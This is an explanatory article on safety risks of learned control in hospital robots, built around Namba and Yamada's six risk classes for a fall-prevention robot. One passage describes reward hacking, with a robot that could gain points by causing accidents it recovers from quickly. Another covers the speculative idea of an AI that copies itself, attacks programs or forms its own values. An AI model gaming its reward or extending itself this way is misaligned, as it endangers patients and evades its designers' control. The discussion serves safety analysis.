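# Reducing the risks of deep learning and deep reinforcement learning in clinical robots

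## Clinical robots and learned control

A clinical robot works on or near patients in a hospital. It may carry medicines along a ward, take a patient's temperature, hold a surgeon's instruments or move a limb during rehabilitation. Most clinical robots follow instructions that engineers wrote in advance, or reproduce the movements of a person's hands. A smaller number, most of them still in research, use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples or by trial and error. Such a network may detect that a patient is about to stand up, or choose the robot's next movement.

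Learned control brings risks that a conventional machine does not have. A network that works well in its training conditions can work badly outside them, and nobody can find the boundary by reading its code. Namba and Yamada (2018), in *Risks of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Fall Prevention Assist*, sorted these risks into six classes for a mobile robot they were developing at Nagoya University to keep patients from falling. Researchers have since proposed measures that include limits on what a network may do in training and separate controllers that override unsafe movements. The Nagoya robot is also a useful example for explaining the basic ideas, because its designers published its settings.

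### Which robots hospitals use

Hospitals routinely use delivery robots on their wards. The best-known American one is Moxi, a wheeled robot from the Texas company Diligent Robotics. In early 2026 the company counted Moxis in 25 hospitals, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, which has 900 beds, uses three of them to move linen, medication and patients' belongings.

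In August 2026 Diligent Robotics (2026) began to roll out Moxi 2.0, the second version of its robot. It uses what the company calls a world model, a term that usually means a network that predicts how a scene will develop. The company feeds experience from its whole fleet back into the model to improve navigation. Its founder, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first version often had to move conservatively and that the new one can move with more confidence without compromising safety. This is the company's own claim, but if it is right, the safety of people in the corridor now depends less on the robot's caution and more on better sensors, faster computing and a learned model.

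It is harder to tell how other delivery robots choose their paths. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) mentions lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and three-dimensional computer vision, but a robot with either could use a neural network or a hand-written program to pick its path. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance of Mobile Robots* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hand-written methods of avoiding obstacles remain widespread in indoor robots, so a robot with learned recognition may well use a hand-written program to control its movement.

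Nursing and transfer robots, which would help a patient out of bed or into a wheelchair, are much less established. NEURA Robotics launched a bed-moving robot on 30 September 2026, but it moves only empty beds, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*. The Nagoya robot was meant to work much closer to patients and was trained in a simulator.

Surgical robots are common, and suppliers sold 8,400 of them in 2025, 57% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*. Nearly all surgical robots, including the da Vinci system, are telemanipulated. The surgeon sits at a console, and the instruments reproduce the surgeon's hand movements. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, cite a count of 49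 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023, 86% of which only assist the surgeon.

Some surgical machines act on their own. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) gives the examples of robots that mill bone for a joint implant and lasers that reshape the cornea. In both cases, the surgeon approves a plan and the machine carries it out under supervision, as a programmed sequence. Autonomy should therefore not be confused with learning. Moxi 2.0 carries laundry and has a learned model. A bone mill cuts living tissue with no hand on the tool, but its path is fixed beforehand.

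Learned surgical movement is still used almost entirely in research. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies, most of them in simulation, and found no report of a robot using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to operate autonomously on a living person. According to *The robotic PIANO* (2026), experimental systems have completed supervised tasks on soft tissue, including joining two ends of intestine, but under controlled conditions.

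The recent evidence on rehabilitation robots is mostly commercial. Sales of rehabilitation and non-invasive therapy robots rose by 106% in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *service robots see global growth boom*. Hospitals and clinics are evidently buying them, but sales figures don't measure how many of the robots adapt to a patient by learning.

How far a result can be trusted depends partly on where the robot was tested. Simulation tests a robot against a computer model of a ward or a body. Testing on a phantom, which is an artificial body part, adds real friction and sensor noise. Animal studies add living tissue, bleeding and breathing, and only clinical use adds patients and busy staff. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, tested learned surgical policies in simulation and on the da Vinci Research Kit, a laboratory version of the surgical robot. This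 is a stronger test than simulation alone, but still very different from an operation. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies that measured the same task in simulation and on real equipment. In the worst case, the success rate was 50 percentage points lower on the real equipment, though in one case it was 10 points higher.

### Recognition, judgement and control

Namba and Yamada divide their robot's work into recognition, judgement and control. In recognition, the robot uses its cameras and laser range finders to describe where people are and how they are standing or sitting. In judgement, it combines this description with the patient's record (earlier falls, medication, walking aids) and what the nurses are doing to decide whether to intervene. In control, it moves, which changes the scene, and the cycle repeats with new sensor readings. In the Nagoya design, each cycle takes 100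 milliseconds.

The input to each cycle is a description made up of 196 numbers. The robot then chooses one of 37 actions: travel at a fixed speed in one of 32 directions, stop, or remove, avoid, transfer or accept a fall risk.

Measures to reduce risk can act at different points in this loop. Cognitive measures improve recognition or judgement. For example, a second camera can cover a blind spot, or a rule can make the robot ask a nurse when it cannot classify what a patient is doing. Control measures, such as a speed limit near a bed, act on the movement itself. The two kinds are harder to separate in end-to-end learning, where many researchers train a single network to turn sensor readings directly into motor commands. Such a robot may have no intermediate result, such as "this patient is getting up", for anyone to check. A limit on the outgoing command still works because it does not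 depend on how the network arrived at that command.

### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a function. In the Nagoya network, this function replaces negative values with zero. That network has three layers that pick out local patterns in the input, followed by six that combine them. Training changes the weights until the output is useful, and training methods differ mainly in where the corrections come from.

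Supervised learning uses examples with known answers. To learn to recognise posture, a network receives thousands of images that people have labelled "sitting" or "standing", and after each error the computer adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. Imitation learning applies this idea to movement, using situations that a human demonstrator met as the examples and what the demonstrator did as the answers. Demonstrators mostly visit situations they handle well, so if the robot makes a small error and drifts into a position that no surgeon would have got into, it has no example to follow. Labelled expert data are also scarce in surgery, which is one reason Shahid and colleagues give for the interest in reinforcement learning.

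Reinforcement learning needs no correct answers. The robot tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The standard description has a few parts:

- The **state** is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot, the patient and the furniture. A real robot never has the whole state, only what its sensors can pick up.
- An **action** is one of the things that the robot can do next.
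- The **reward** scores the result. For obstacle avoidance, Zhao and colleagues describe a typical design with a large bonus for reaching the destination, a very large penalty for a collision, and smaller graded amounts for keeping a safe distance and heading the right way.
- The **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- The **policy** is the learned rule that turns what the robot observes into an action.

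The discount factor affects safety. Namba and Yamada set it at 0.9, so a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35% of its value (0.9 to the tenth power). If each 100-millisecond cycle is one step, ten steps take one second, and a fall five seconds away would count for about 0.5% as much as a fall now. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would count for about 60% as much. A designer who wants a robot to act early on a fall risk has to get both the discount factor and the size of the penalty right.

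Many methods work by estimating a Q-value: the total discounted reward to expect after taking a given action in a given state and choosing well from then on. The policy is then simply to take the action with the highest Q-value. The robot begins with poor estimates and corrects them after each step with the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here, s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the new state. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available in the new state. The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The expression in parentheses is the error, which is the value the step turned out to have minus the value the robot had estimated.

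Suppose a robot is two metres from a patient in a corridor. Its Q-value is 4.0 for driving on and 3.7 for stopping, so it drives on. The patient steps sideways, the robot passes too close and the reward is −1. In the new state, the best available action has a Q-value of 2.0. With γ at 0.9, the step was worth −1 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 0.8, which is 3.2 less than the estimate. With α at 0.1, the new Q-value for driving on is 4.0 − 0.1 × 3.2 = 3.68. This is below the 3.7 for stopping, so the robot will stop the next time it meets the same state.

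The example also shows why a robot has to explore. If it always took the action that currently looks best, it might never discover that stopping is better. Developers usually address this by making some actions random. In the Nagoya study, the share of random actions fell from 90% at the start of training to 1%. No hospital could allow a robot to act so randomly beside a patient, which is the main reason such training takes place in simulators.

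A state made up of 196 numbers has far too many possible values for a table of Q-values. A deep Q-network, the form of deep reinforcement learning that Namba and Yamada used, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. The computer stores past steps, draws random batches of them and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error. It calculates the target with an older copy of the network so that the target doesn't shift with every correction. Unlike the entries in a table, the Q-values for all states depend on the same weights, so a correction for one corridor also changes the Q-values for other corridors, including ones where the robot already behaved well.

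Deep Q-networks can also overestimate how good an action is, because their updates use the highest estimated next value, even when that estimate is too high by chance. Zhao and colleagues warn that in busy surroundings this can lead to aggressive driving and collisions. The networks also choose from a short list of directions, which makes paths jerky on robots that steer like a car. Newer systems therefore often use an actor–critic design, in which one network (the actor) outputs a continuous command, such as a speed and a turning rate, and another (the critic) estimates how good that command is.

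### Fixed thresholds and learned boundaries

The Nagoya project also includes the alternative to a network, a rule with a fixed threshold. On its fall-risk sheet, a patient gets one point for each item that applies, such as dizziness, sleeping pills or frequent trips to the toilet at night. A total of 0 to 5 points means low risk, 6 to 15 means moderate risk, and 16 or more, with at least one point in every category, means high risk.

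This rule has defects that a careful nurse could find in a few minutes and correct with a pen. It doesn't account for a wet floor, because the sheet has no item for one. Read literally, it also gives no grade to a patient who has 16 points but none in one of the categories.

The same is true of conventional movement control. A common planner, the dynamic window approach, relies on the assumption that obstacles will keep moving as they are now. It fails when a pedestrian turns suddenly, but engineers know this in advance and can make the robot slow down near people. Such caution reduces performance. Hu and colleagues argue that rule-based control in surgery has to be so conservative, and handles soft tissue so poorly, that it often fails at the task.

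A network usually does better than hand-written rules on cases that resemble its training data without matching them, and Namba and Yamada give this as their reason for using one. It can do this because no person wrote down the conditions under which it acts, but that also makes it hard to check. No line of its code corresponds to "16 points" or to "obstacles keep moving as they are". All the weights together determine the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior, and two situations that look alike to a nurse may fall on different sides of it. Engineers can search for the boundary by testing, and some mathematical methods can bound it for small networks, but engineers cannot read it directly from the weights.

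### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use the words "harm", "hazard" and "risk" more strictly than most people do. Harm is injury or damage to health. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a heavy robot moving through a corridor. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a robot that often brushes against sleeves may carry less risk than one that very rarely knocks over a frail patient.

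Engineers customarily reduce risk in three steps, starting with the most reliable. They first make the design safer, for example by building a light robot with a low top speed so that it cannot hit anyone hard. They then add protective devices, such as a bumper that cuts motor power on contact. Last, they give users warnings, instructions and training to address the remaining risk. A light robot stays light even if its software fails, whereas a bumper has to work at the moment of contact and a warning helps only if a nurse remembers it.

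Learned control is hard to classify in this scheme. Training a policy to slow down near patients resembles safer design because it changes the robot itself, but unlike a weight limit, the learned behavior may fail in situations that the training did not cover. It seems more prudent to rely on the physical limits and protective devices, and to use good training to reduce how often they are needed.

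*Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how clinical researchers record harm and hazards when testing a ward robot. The trial included 72 patients in three hospitals in China who were in isolation after treatment with radioactive iodine. The robot and staff using ordinary instruments each measured every patient's temperature, blood pressure and radiation, in random order. The paper does not describe how the robot navigated, so its results are evidence about safety recording but not about learned control.

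The researchers recorded both faults in the robot and adverse events in patients. The fault checklist covered whether the robot collided with anything, wandered or rotated at random, drove off before a measurement was finished, squeezed an arm too hard with the blood-pressure cuff, or crashed. Most of these are hazards, and the checklist captures them even when nobody is hurt. The researchers recorded no safety faults. Twelve patients had 13 adverse events, none of them serious, and the researchers attributed none to the robot.

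It is a good result that none of the 72 patients had a robot-related event, but with so few patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 4% at the 95% confidence level. The trial also excluded people over 65 and anyone with cognitive impairment, hearing loss or poor eyesight. Impaired sight, impaired hearing and poor memory all add points on the Nagoya fall-risk sheet, so the trial largely excluded the patients a fall-prevention robot would mainly serve.

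## Six classes of risk in a hospital robot that learns

Namba and Yamada designed their robot for a hospital with more than 1,000 beds and more than 2,000 outpatients a day. Nurses there cannot watch everyone who might fall, and they may not have time for careful risk assessments. The robot would do some of the watching and help when a fall seemed likely. Namba and Yamada (2018) had proposed a similar robot a few months earlier, mainly to prevent slips, in *Fall Risk Reduction for the Elderly by Using Mobile Robots*. In *Risks of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Fall Prevention Assist*, they extended the idea to a patient's whole stay and considered what could go wrong when a neural network controls the robot.

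### From arrival to discharge

The causes of falls change as a patient moves through the hospital. On arrival, they include wet floors, doormats, escalators and getting out of a car. In the waiting room, a patient may lean on a chair that slides or has no back. Sedation and anaesthesia add to the risk after surgery and may still affect the patient at discharge. During rehabilitation, a patient may fall because one helper does a job that needs two, or leads the patient by both hands. In the hospital room, patients lean on drip stands, or walk to the toilet alone because they feel confident or don't like to press the call button.

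The system first does a quick screening at the entrance, using cameras and laser range finders on the robot and on equipment such as reception machines to identify people who look likely to fall. It stores the result in the patient's electronic record, where staff and the robot can use it. The 32-item fall-risk sheet is then used to grade each patient. The high grade requires a point in every category, including one for earlier falls, fainting and convulsions, so a patient with no such history cannot be graded high-risk, even if they take several sedatives.

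An image may show a walking stick, but most items on the sheet, such as sleeping pills or poor memory, don't show up on camera, so the network also needs the medical record. Namba and Yamada acknowledge that getting patients' consent for this is difficult. They rely on an article of Japan's personal information law that, in their reading, permits the use of images and records to protect a patient's life or health.

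Because the robot travels at a fixed speed, the network can steer it around a patient or stop it, but cannot slow it down as it gets close. A separate speed limiter would have to do that.

Four of the network's 37 actions (remove, avoid, transfer and accept) come from risk management, where they describe what an organisation can do about any risk. Somebody has to program what the robot physically does in each case. For a wet floor, "remove" might mean calling a cleaner and "avoid" might mean leading the patient another way. "Accept" lets the robot leave a risk alone, which is sometimes the right choice because a robot that reacted to every small risk would constantly be in the way.

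During training in the simulator, the robot gained or lost points for achieving its purpose, the effect of its intervention, efficiency in transferring a patient, and safety. The balance between these matters because if the robot gains as many points for a fast transfer as it loses for a rough one, training gives it no incentive to be gentle.

### The six classes

Namba and Yamada paired each of their six classes with a harm and a measure, as the table shows.

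| Class | How the risk arises | Hospital example | Harm | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | The patient or the ward no longer resembles the training data | Staff sedate a patient or move them to another ward | Fracture from a fall | Detect the change and its speed, and update the network |
| Error, gap and delay | Sensors misread the scene, the simulator differs from the ward, or a command comes too late | The robot misjudges a patient's position while helping them out of bed | Fracture from a collision or fall | Vary the training data, combine several networks, and simulate noise and delay |
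| Design | People choose unsuitable inputs, rewards, actions or training settings | A patient slips while the robot helps them move | Fracture from a collision, slip or fall | External monitoring, an emergency stop and safety verification |
| AI independence | The AI goes beyond what its designers intended | The robot guesses at something that it cannot see | Attack on a person | Interaction with people, and a way for them to stop the robot |
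| Human mind | People act with malice, carelessness or misuse the robot | Someone uses the robot to hurt a patient | Injury | Ethical guidelines, education, safety standards and law |
| Weakness of resilience | Nobody has planned for what follows an accident | A patient is badly hurt and staff have no recovery procedure | Longer hospital stay | Set out recovery procedures, simulate them and reward fast recovery |

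**Change** is the problem of distribution shift. A network may learn how a patient usually gets out of bed, but the same patient moves differently after a sedative. Namba and Yamada want the robot to notice that something has changed and how quickly it is changing. They propose a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, or a network that processes several streams of images. Either should forecast events a few seconds ahead, and developers would keep retraining it as conditions change. However, the detector is itself a neural network, so it may also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

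**Error, gap and delay** covers the differences between what the robot assumes and what is physically there. Delay is the easiest to calculate. A robot travelling at one metre per second moves 10 centimetres in each 100-millisecond cycle. If sensing, recognition and control together take three cycles, the robot has moved 30 centimetres by the time it acts, and the patient may have moved too. Training with simulated delay can teach a policy to allow for this, but only when the real delay is roughly as long as the simulated one.

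Namba and Yamada don't regard every recognition error as a defect, because a network that gets all of its training examples right may have memorised them and do worse on new ones. Coping with variety therefore requires some loss of accuracy in training. This is a reasonable rule for training, but a ward still needs a limit on how often the robot may fail to detect a person.

**Design** is the broadest class. It includes too little variety in the training data, too little exploration, too little training, a badly chosen network, tampering by outsiders, and the definitions of states, rewards and actions. For example, the robot moves at a fixed speed, and training can't teach its network to use an action that the designers left out. Namba and Yamada propose an external monitor that stops the robot when it behaves abnormally. Unlike better training, this monitor can work even if the network is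 wrong.

**AI independence** is the most speculative class. Namba and Yamada write that an AI might repair or copy itself, extend its own functions, attack other programs and develop its own values. They also give a more ordinary example, in which the robot fills in what it cannot see. A network that estimates posture may output a position for a patient's leg even when a blanket covers it. The estimate may be wrong, but the rest of the robot will treat it as an observation unless the network also reports its uncertainty.

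The **human mind** class covers what people do to the robot and what it learns from them. Namba and Yamada mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist and sexist messages in 2016 after learning from Twitter users. A hospital robot could pick up bad habits even from people who mean no harm. If staff lead patients by both hands, which the study lists as inappropriate care, a robot trained to imitate them may do the same. Ethical guidelines would do little to prevent this, so developers would have to check the demonstrations before training on them.

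**Weakness of resilience** concerns recovery. Namba and Yamada suggest four ways to measure it: how long the patient takes to recover, how long it takes to restore the surroundings, how long staff need to return to routine work, and how much of the hospital's bed capacity the recovery takes up. In their simulator, they rewarded the robot for quick recovery after an accident and penalized it for delay. They report no recovery times from this training.

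### Comparison with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Namba and Yamada cite an earlier and better-known list. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five research problems about accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design. They group the problems by origin:

- **Side effects** and **reward hacking** come from a wrong objective. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) illustrates side effects with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. A system hacks its reward when it finds a loophole that earns points without doing the job properly.
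- **Scalable supervision**, also called scalable oversight, is the problem of training a system when it costs too much to judge its work often.
- **Safe exploration** and **distribution shift** concern behavior during learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a robot that tries out faster ways to mop and must not push the mop into an electrical outlet. Distribution shift has the same meaning as elsewhere in this subject: the conditions of use differ from those of training.

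The two lists overlap most on distribution shift, which corresponds to the Nagoya class of change and to part of the gap between simulator and ward. They overlap less on side effects. Namba and Yamada recommend rewards that account for social influence, but they have no separate class for damage that the objective does not penalise. A robot rewarded for getting a patient to the toilet quickly might push a drip stand out of the way, and its designers could penalise this only if they had thought of drip stands in advance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* points out that a complex environment contains too many such objects to list.

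Reward hacking is a more serious omission. Namba and Yamada include malicious hacking from outside in their account of the problem, but that is a matter of computer security. In reward hacking, the program works as written and the robot exploits a loophole in the reward. Their own reward for quick recovery could create such a loophole. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for an accident and earns 12 for a quick recovery. It then gains 2 points from each accident it recovers from quickly, which gives it an incentive to cause accidents. Namba and Yamada do not report any such behavior. A larger penalty for accidents would remove the incentive, but a designer has to know about the problem to check for it.

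Their list also has no class for scalable supervision. The robot makes a decision every 100 milliseconds, or 36,000 an hour, and a nurse could judge at most a tiny fraction of them. Namba and Yamada worry that the robot will explore too little, whereas Amodei and colleagues worry about what a system might do while it explores. Training in the simulator avoids that danger, but it would return if a hospital let its robot keep learning by trial and error on the ward.

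The Nagoya list is wider in other respects, covering delays between sensing and movement, deliberate misuse and the period after an accident. Amodei and colleagues define accidents in a way that excludes deliberate misuse, and none of their five problems is about recovery after an accident. This was a sensible limit for a research agenda, but a hospital also has to deal with malicious users and injured patients. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, cited in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, also widened the subject by adding monitoring and effects on whole systems.

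The problems in the 2016 list have also proved easier to test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of them, including side effects and reward hacking, into small simulations in which a program moves around a grid. The researchers compared the reward the program could see with what they actually wanted. With some tuning, two standard learning algorithms earned the visible reward quite well, but they failed on the problems where this reward left out part of what the designer intended. The researchers expected this, because nothing in the algorithms addressed the missing part. The grids are far simpler than a ward, but the experiment shows that failures within a class of risk can be measured.

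Researchers could test some of the Nagoya classes in the same way. They could add 300 milliseconds of delay to a simulator and count the collisions, or train a robot with unsedated patients and test it with sedated ones. An equivalent test for AI independence is much harder to think of, because its definition doesn't specify a behavior to look for.

### Overlaps and missing probabilities

A good classification usually sorts things by one principle, but the Nagoya classes use several. Change and delay are causes of failure, human mind concerns who is responsible, and weakness of resilience concerns what happens afterwards, whatever the cause. One accident can therefore belong to several classes. Suppose a patient stands up after a sedative, the network fails to recognise the movement, and the robot stays where it is while the patient falls. This is a change in the patient and a recognition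 error, and it may also be a design fault, because the developers trained the network without sedated patients. If staff then have no plan for helping the patient, it is also a weakness of resilience. Two hospitals that counted accidents by class could get quite different totals from the same events.

The classes also overlap in the harms they cause, since three of the six lead to fractures. A bigger problem is that Namba and Yamada state the kind of injury but don't estimate how often it would happen. They still rank design, AI autonomy and the human mind as the most important risks, but their study provides no data to support this order. A hospital with a limited budget might do better to start with recognition errors and delays, which it can measure.

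They do cite a probabilistic approach by Nakabo, Fujiwara and Sumi, who proposed treating errors in AI functions as random faults, much as engineers treat failures of a mechanical part. But a network's errors tend to cluster. A network that misreads one patient under a blanket may misread every patient under a similar blanket, and an average error rate can hide this. Even so, an error rate for each ward and type of patient would be more useful than a list with no numbers.

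The claims about AI creativity have the weakest support. No experiment in the study shows the robot repairing itself, copying itself or forming its own values. The deep Q-network that Namba and Yamada describe has one output for each of its 37 actions, and training changes the Q-values without adding new actions. The network can select an action that drives the robot into someone, but it has no output for attacking another program. The risk may be greater in AI systems that can write and run software. For this robot, it seems better to look for the cause of a collision in an error or a design fault.

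There is a good case for the list's breadth. Namba and Yamada argue that earlier studies paid too little attention to how people develop an AI system and update it in use, so they follow the system from planning to disposal. This adds hazards that a test of the finished network would miss, such as an update that makes the robot worse. They also admit that their previous list left out what happens after an accident. Recovery belongs in a hospital's safety plan, even if it fits awkwardly in a list of causes, because how soon help arrives and how well staff respond may matter a great deal to a frail patient with a broken hip.

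The classes are therefore most useful as a checklist. A checklist is meant to remind engineers of things they might otherwise forget, so overlap does little harm, and finding the same fault twice only wastes time. The list is much less suitable for counting accidents or deciding which risk to reduce first.

The measures also differ in how far they depend on the network. For change, for error and delay, and for resilience, Namba and Yamada rely mainly on more or better training. If the training misses a situation, these measures may all fail together. The emergency stop and a person's ability to interrupt the robot are more independent, provided that they don't rely on the same network to recognise the danger. Guidelines and education depend on people following them. A hospital that adopted one measure for each of the six classes would therefore have considerably fewer than six independent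 layers of protection.

### What the studies measured

The 2018 study presents a design and an analysis of its risks, but does not compare the robot's safety with and without the proposed measures. Namba and Yamada say that the results "suggest" the measures are useful, and leave a comparison of nurses with and without robots in a real hospital to future work.

They also did not measure whether a learned model predicts falls better than a threshold. *Deep Learning on Hester Davis Scores* (2025) later provided some evidence that it can. For the Hester Davis score, another scale that hospitals use to rate fall risk, the researchers compared the usual threshold with an approach that predicts the next risk from the current score and with a deep-learning model that uses all the earlier scores. They found that deep learning can outperform the threshold because it picks up patterns over time. A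 patient whose score has risen for three days may be in more danger than one whose score is high but steady. The study involved no robot, so it supports using learning to predict risk, but not to control movement.

A student project at Yamada's laboratory illustrates the practical work involved. In *A Study on Autonomous Motion Planning of Mobile Robot*, Yang collected 2,900 images of hospital hazards, 100 for each of 29 categories, and used them to retrain an existing object detector, which could then recognise a hospital bed for the first time. Yang also planned safe routes across a simple simulated map with marked danger spots. Although the title mentions "deep reinforcement learning", the published planning algorithm calculates the best route from a known model of the map and does not train a neural network to control movement. Yang acknowledged that 29 categories were too few for real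 use and that most of the work of joining the detector to the planner remained.

Namba and Yamada developed the recognition side further in *Automatic primary screening and real-time risk assessment method using deep learning* (2019). For *A safety control method of assistive autonomous mobile robot using deep learning* (2020), they ran patient-simulation experiments on the university campus and drew up a list of risks from the results, a firmer basis for the list than reasoning alone. In a case study, their risk reduction measures lowered "the error rate during learning" by about 30%, the only published figure that bears directly on those measures.

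The abstract does not define this error, and the possible meanings differ a great deal:

- If it is the share of scenes that the network misread, the measures improved recognition.
- If it is the share of training runs that ended in a collision or a fall, the result is direct evidence about safety, at least under the conditions of the experiment.
- If it is the difference between estimated and target Q-values, the network got better at predicting its rewards. This says little about safety if the rewards leave out something important, such as whether the patient is in pain.

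It is also unclear whether the 30% is relative or absolute. A 30% reduction could mean that an error rate dropped from 10% to 7%, or from 50% to 20%. In either case, the figure describes the learning period, not the finished robot. At most, it is evidence that the measures improved training in one case study. It can't show how many falls they would prevent or which of the six classes of risk they help with.

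Namba next reduced the number of choices that designers make by hand. In *A study on decision method for fall risk reduction measures*, Namba (2020) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from what experienced clinical staff do. The method also inferred the definitions of the actions. According to Namba, the results suggest that the system can learn strategies behind the staff's behavior, such as the use of leverage. This moves some of the risk from the design class to the human mind class, because mistakes in the staff's technique can now enter the reward.

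Namba's doctoral thesis, *A study on intelligent processing of autonomous mobile robots using deep learning*, combines the two lines of work. For recognition, Namba built a dataset of 16,000 items and compared automatic screening with the usual method, in which staff look at patients, interview them and fill in a checklist. Namba reports that the automatic method was faster, more comprehensive and more accurate, and could find risks that even experienced staff tend to miss, such as a patient using a walking aid incorrectly. The thesis summary gives no figures for these advantages.

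The thesis's evidence on choosing interventions comes from simulation. Namba compared the simulated interventions with the movements of experienced staff, looked for reasons for the differences and used them to discuss the method's limits. The thesis also gives the system a more cautious role than before. It recommends an intervention to the medical staff, so a nurse can reject a bad suggestion before it affects the patient. A robot that moves on its own every 100 milliseconds gives staff no such opportunity, so results for the recommendation system do not carry over to it.

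*AI safety and quality management method of autonomous mobile robots* (Namba, 2021) noted that the existing guidelines for AI quality covered only supervised learning. This left a gap, since a reinforcement learner has no set of correct answers to score it against. Namba proposed that developers of robots with deep reinforcement learning keep records of their quality assessments as evidence. However, such records can only show how well a robot performed in the tests that someone chose to run.

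The most recent studies return to a question that the 2018 design left to its engineers: what the robot should know about a patient and what it should be rewarded for. *A study on nursing assist system using deep reinforcement learning* (Namba, 2023) used 12 theories of nursing to choose the states, actions and rewards. Virginia Henderson's theory, for instance, describes nursing as help with basic needs such as moving, eating and sleeping, which suggests that a robot should not prevent falls simply by keeping patients in bed. A companion paper from Japan's mechanical engineering society, *Problems and Countermeasures of a Nursing Support Method* (Namba, 2023), extended the analysis to 21 theorists.

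Namba also identified a limit of the simulator. It can test how efficiently the robot works, whether it keeps a safe distance according to its sensors, and how a patient outwardly responds. It does not capture what Namba calls internal feedback, which presumably includes fear, pain or embarrassment. A patient who is afraid of the robot may hurry away from it, which can cause a fall. Namba suggested using a virtual environment in which avatars represent people, but left this for future work.

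## Recognising patients, staff and unfamiliar conditions

A robot can act only on what it recognises, whatever reward its designers choose. If it mistakes a patient who is getting up for one who is turning over, the patient may fall even if the rest of the robot's control system works perfectly. The robot also has to distinguish patients from staff, because a nurse leaning over the side of a bed needs space, while a confused patient doing the same may need help.

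### How recognition fails

Some errors come from the sensor. Low sunlight can wash out a camera image, and a laser beam at shin height passes under a tabletop. Other errors come from the network, which may misclassify even a clear image. Namba and Yamada object to comparing a network's accuracy with a sensor's performance, because the network depends on the sensor's data. They would compare the whole application with and without the network. On a ward, that could mean counting how many patients the robot detects getting up with the network, and how many with a simple distance rule.

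A robot cannot recognise a person its sensors have not detected. Basic reinforcement learning theory assumes that the whole state is visible, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a limited or blocked field of view can therefore lead to bad decisions. A better classifier cannot find a patient hidden behind an open door, so the robot has to allow for the possibility that someone is there, usually by slowing down.

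Distribution shift can change a robot's camera images, what they mean, or both. Different beds and floors in a new ward, or different shadows in the evening, change the image but not what the patient is doing. Sedation is harder to deal with because it can make a movement more dangerous without changing how it looks on camera. A slow roll towards the edge of the bed may be harmless in an alert patient but dangerous in a sedated one. A detector of unfamiliar images would not pick up the difference, so the robot would need the medication record to tell the two apart.

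The most dangerous mistakes are wrong answers to which the network assigns a high probability. Many classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all classes. Suppose a network knows only "sitting" and "standing", and the patient is lying on the floor. If the scores are 5 for sitting and 0 for standing, the probability of sitting is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁰), or about 99.3%. Softmax only compares the available answers, so one of them can get a high probability even when both are wrong.

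Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* that even generative models, which learn how their training data are distributed, tend to underestimate their uncertainty in unfamiliar states. A robot's stated confidence is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when staff would have the greatest need for it.

### Delay

A robot can also recognise a patient correctly but too late. If the two approach each other at 1 metre per second each, the gap between them closes at 2 metres per second. If sensing, recognition and control take 400 milliseconds (four of the Nagoya robot's cycles), the gap shrinks by 80 centimetres before the robot responds.

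The robot then has to brake. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, it travels another 50 centimetres before it stops, and the patient walks 1 metre in that time. The robot therefore has to recognise the patient from at least 2.3 metres away. It would still need 1.5 metres with no delay, but only about 90 centimetres if it travelled at 0.3 metres per second with the original delay. Driving slowly at a blind corner therefore helps more than a faster network.

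Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare has a test for carts that follow workers, which checks sensing, delay and braking together. Testers dress a mannequin in work trousers of the usual color, pull it along at 2 metres per second with the cart following, and then stop the mannequin. The cart passes if it stops at least 30 centimetres away. A cart with a delay of 400 milliseconds would travel 80 centimetres before it began to brake. The test is for workplaces, but a hospital could easily adapt it by dressing the mannequin in a gown and adding a walking frame.

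### Varied training data and memory

The simplest way to prepare a network for new conditions is to train it on a wider range of conditions. Developers can collect images from several wards, or make altered copies of the images they have, for example by darkening them or covering part of the patient. This second method, called data augmentation, helps with the kinds of variation the developers thought of.

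Empleo and colleagues trained a suturing robot on examples with the phantom in many different positions. When they moved the phantom during a test, the robot often followed it without any rise in uncertainty, because the new scene resembled a familiar starting position. Its uncertainty rose considerably when the camera had a poor angle that was missing from the training data.

A network with memory can use a sequence of images to distinguish movements that may look identical for a moment, such as a patient turning over and a patient getting up. Memory also allows a robot that saw a patient walk behind a curtain to keep treating that space as occupied, but it doesn't help if the patient was already there when the robot arrived. It can also add delay, because the network may need several images to recognise a movement. At ten images per second, eight images take most of a second to collect.

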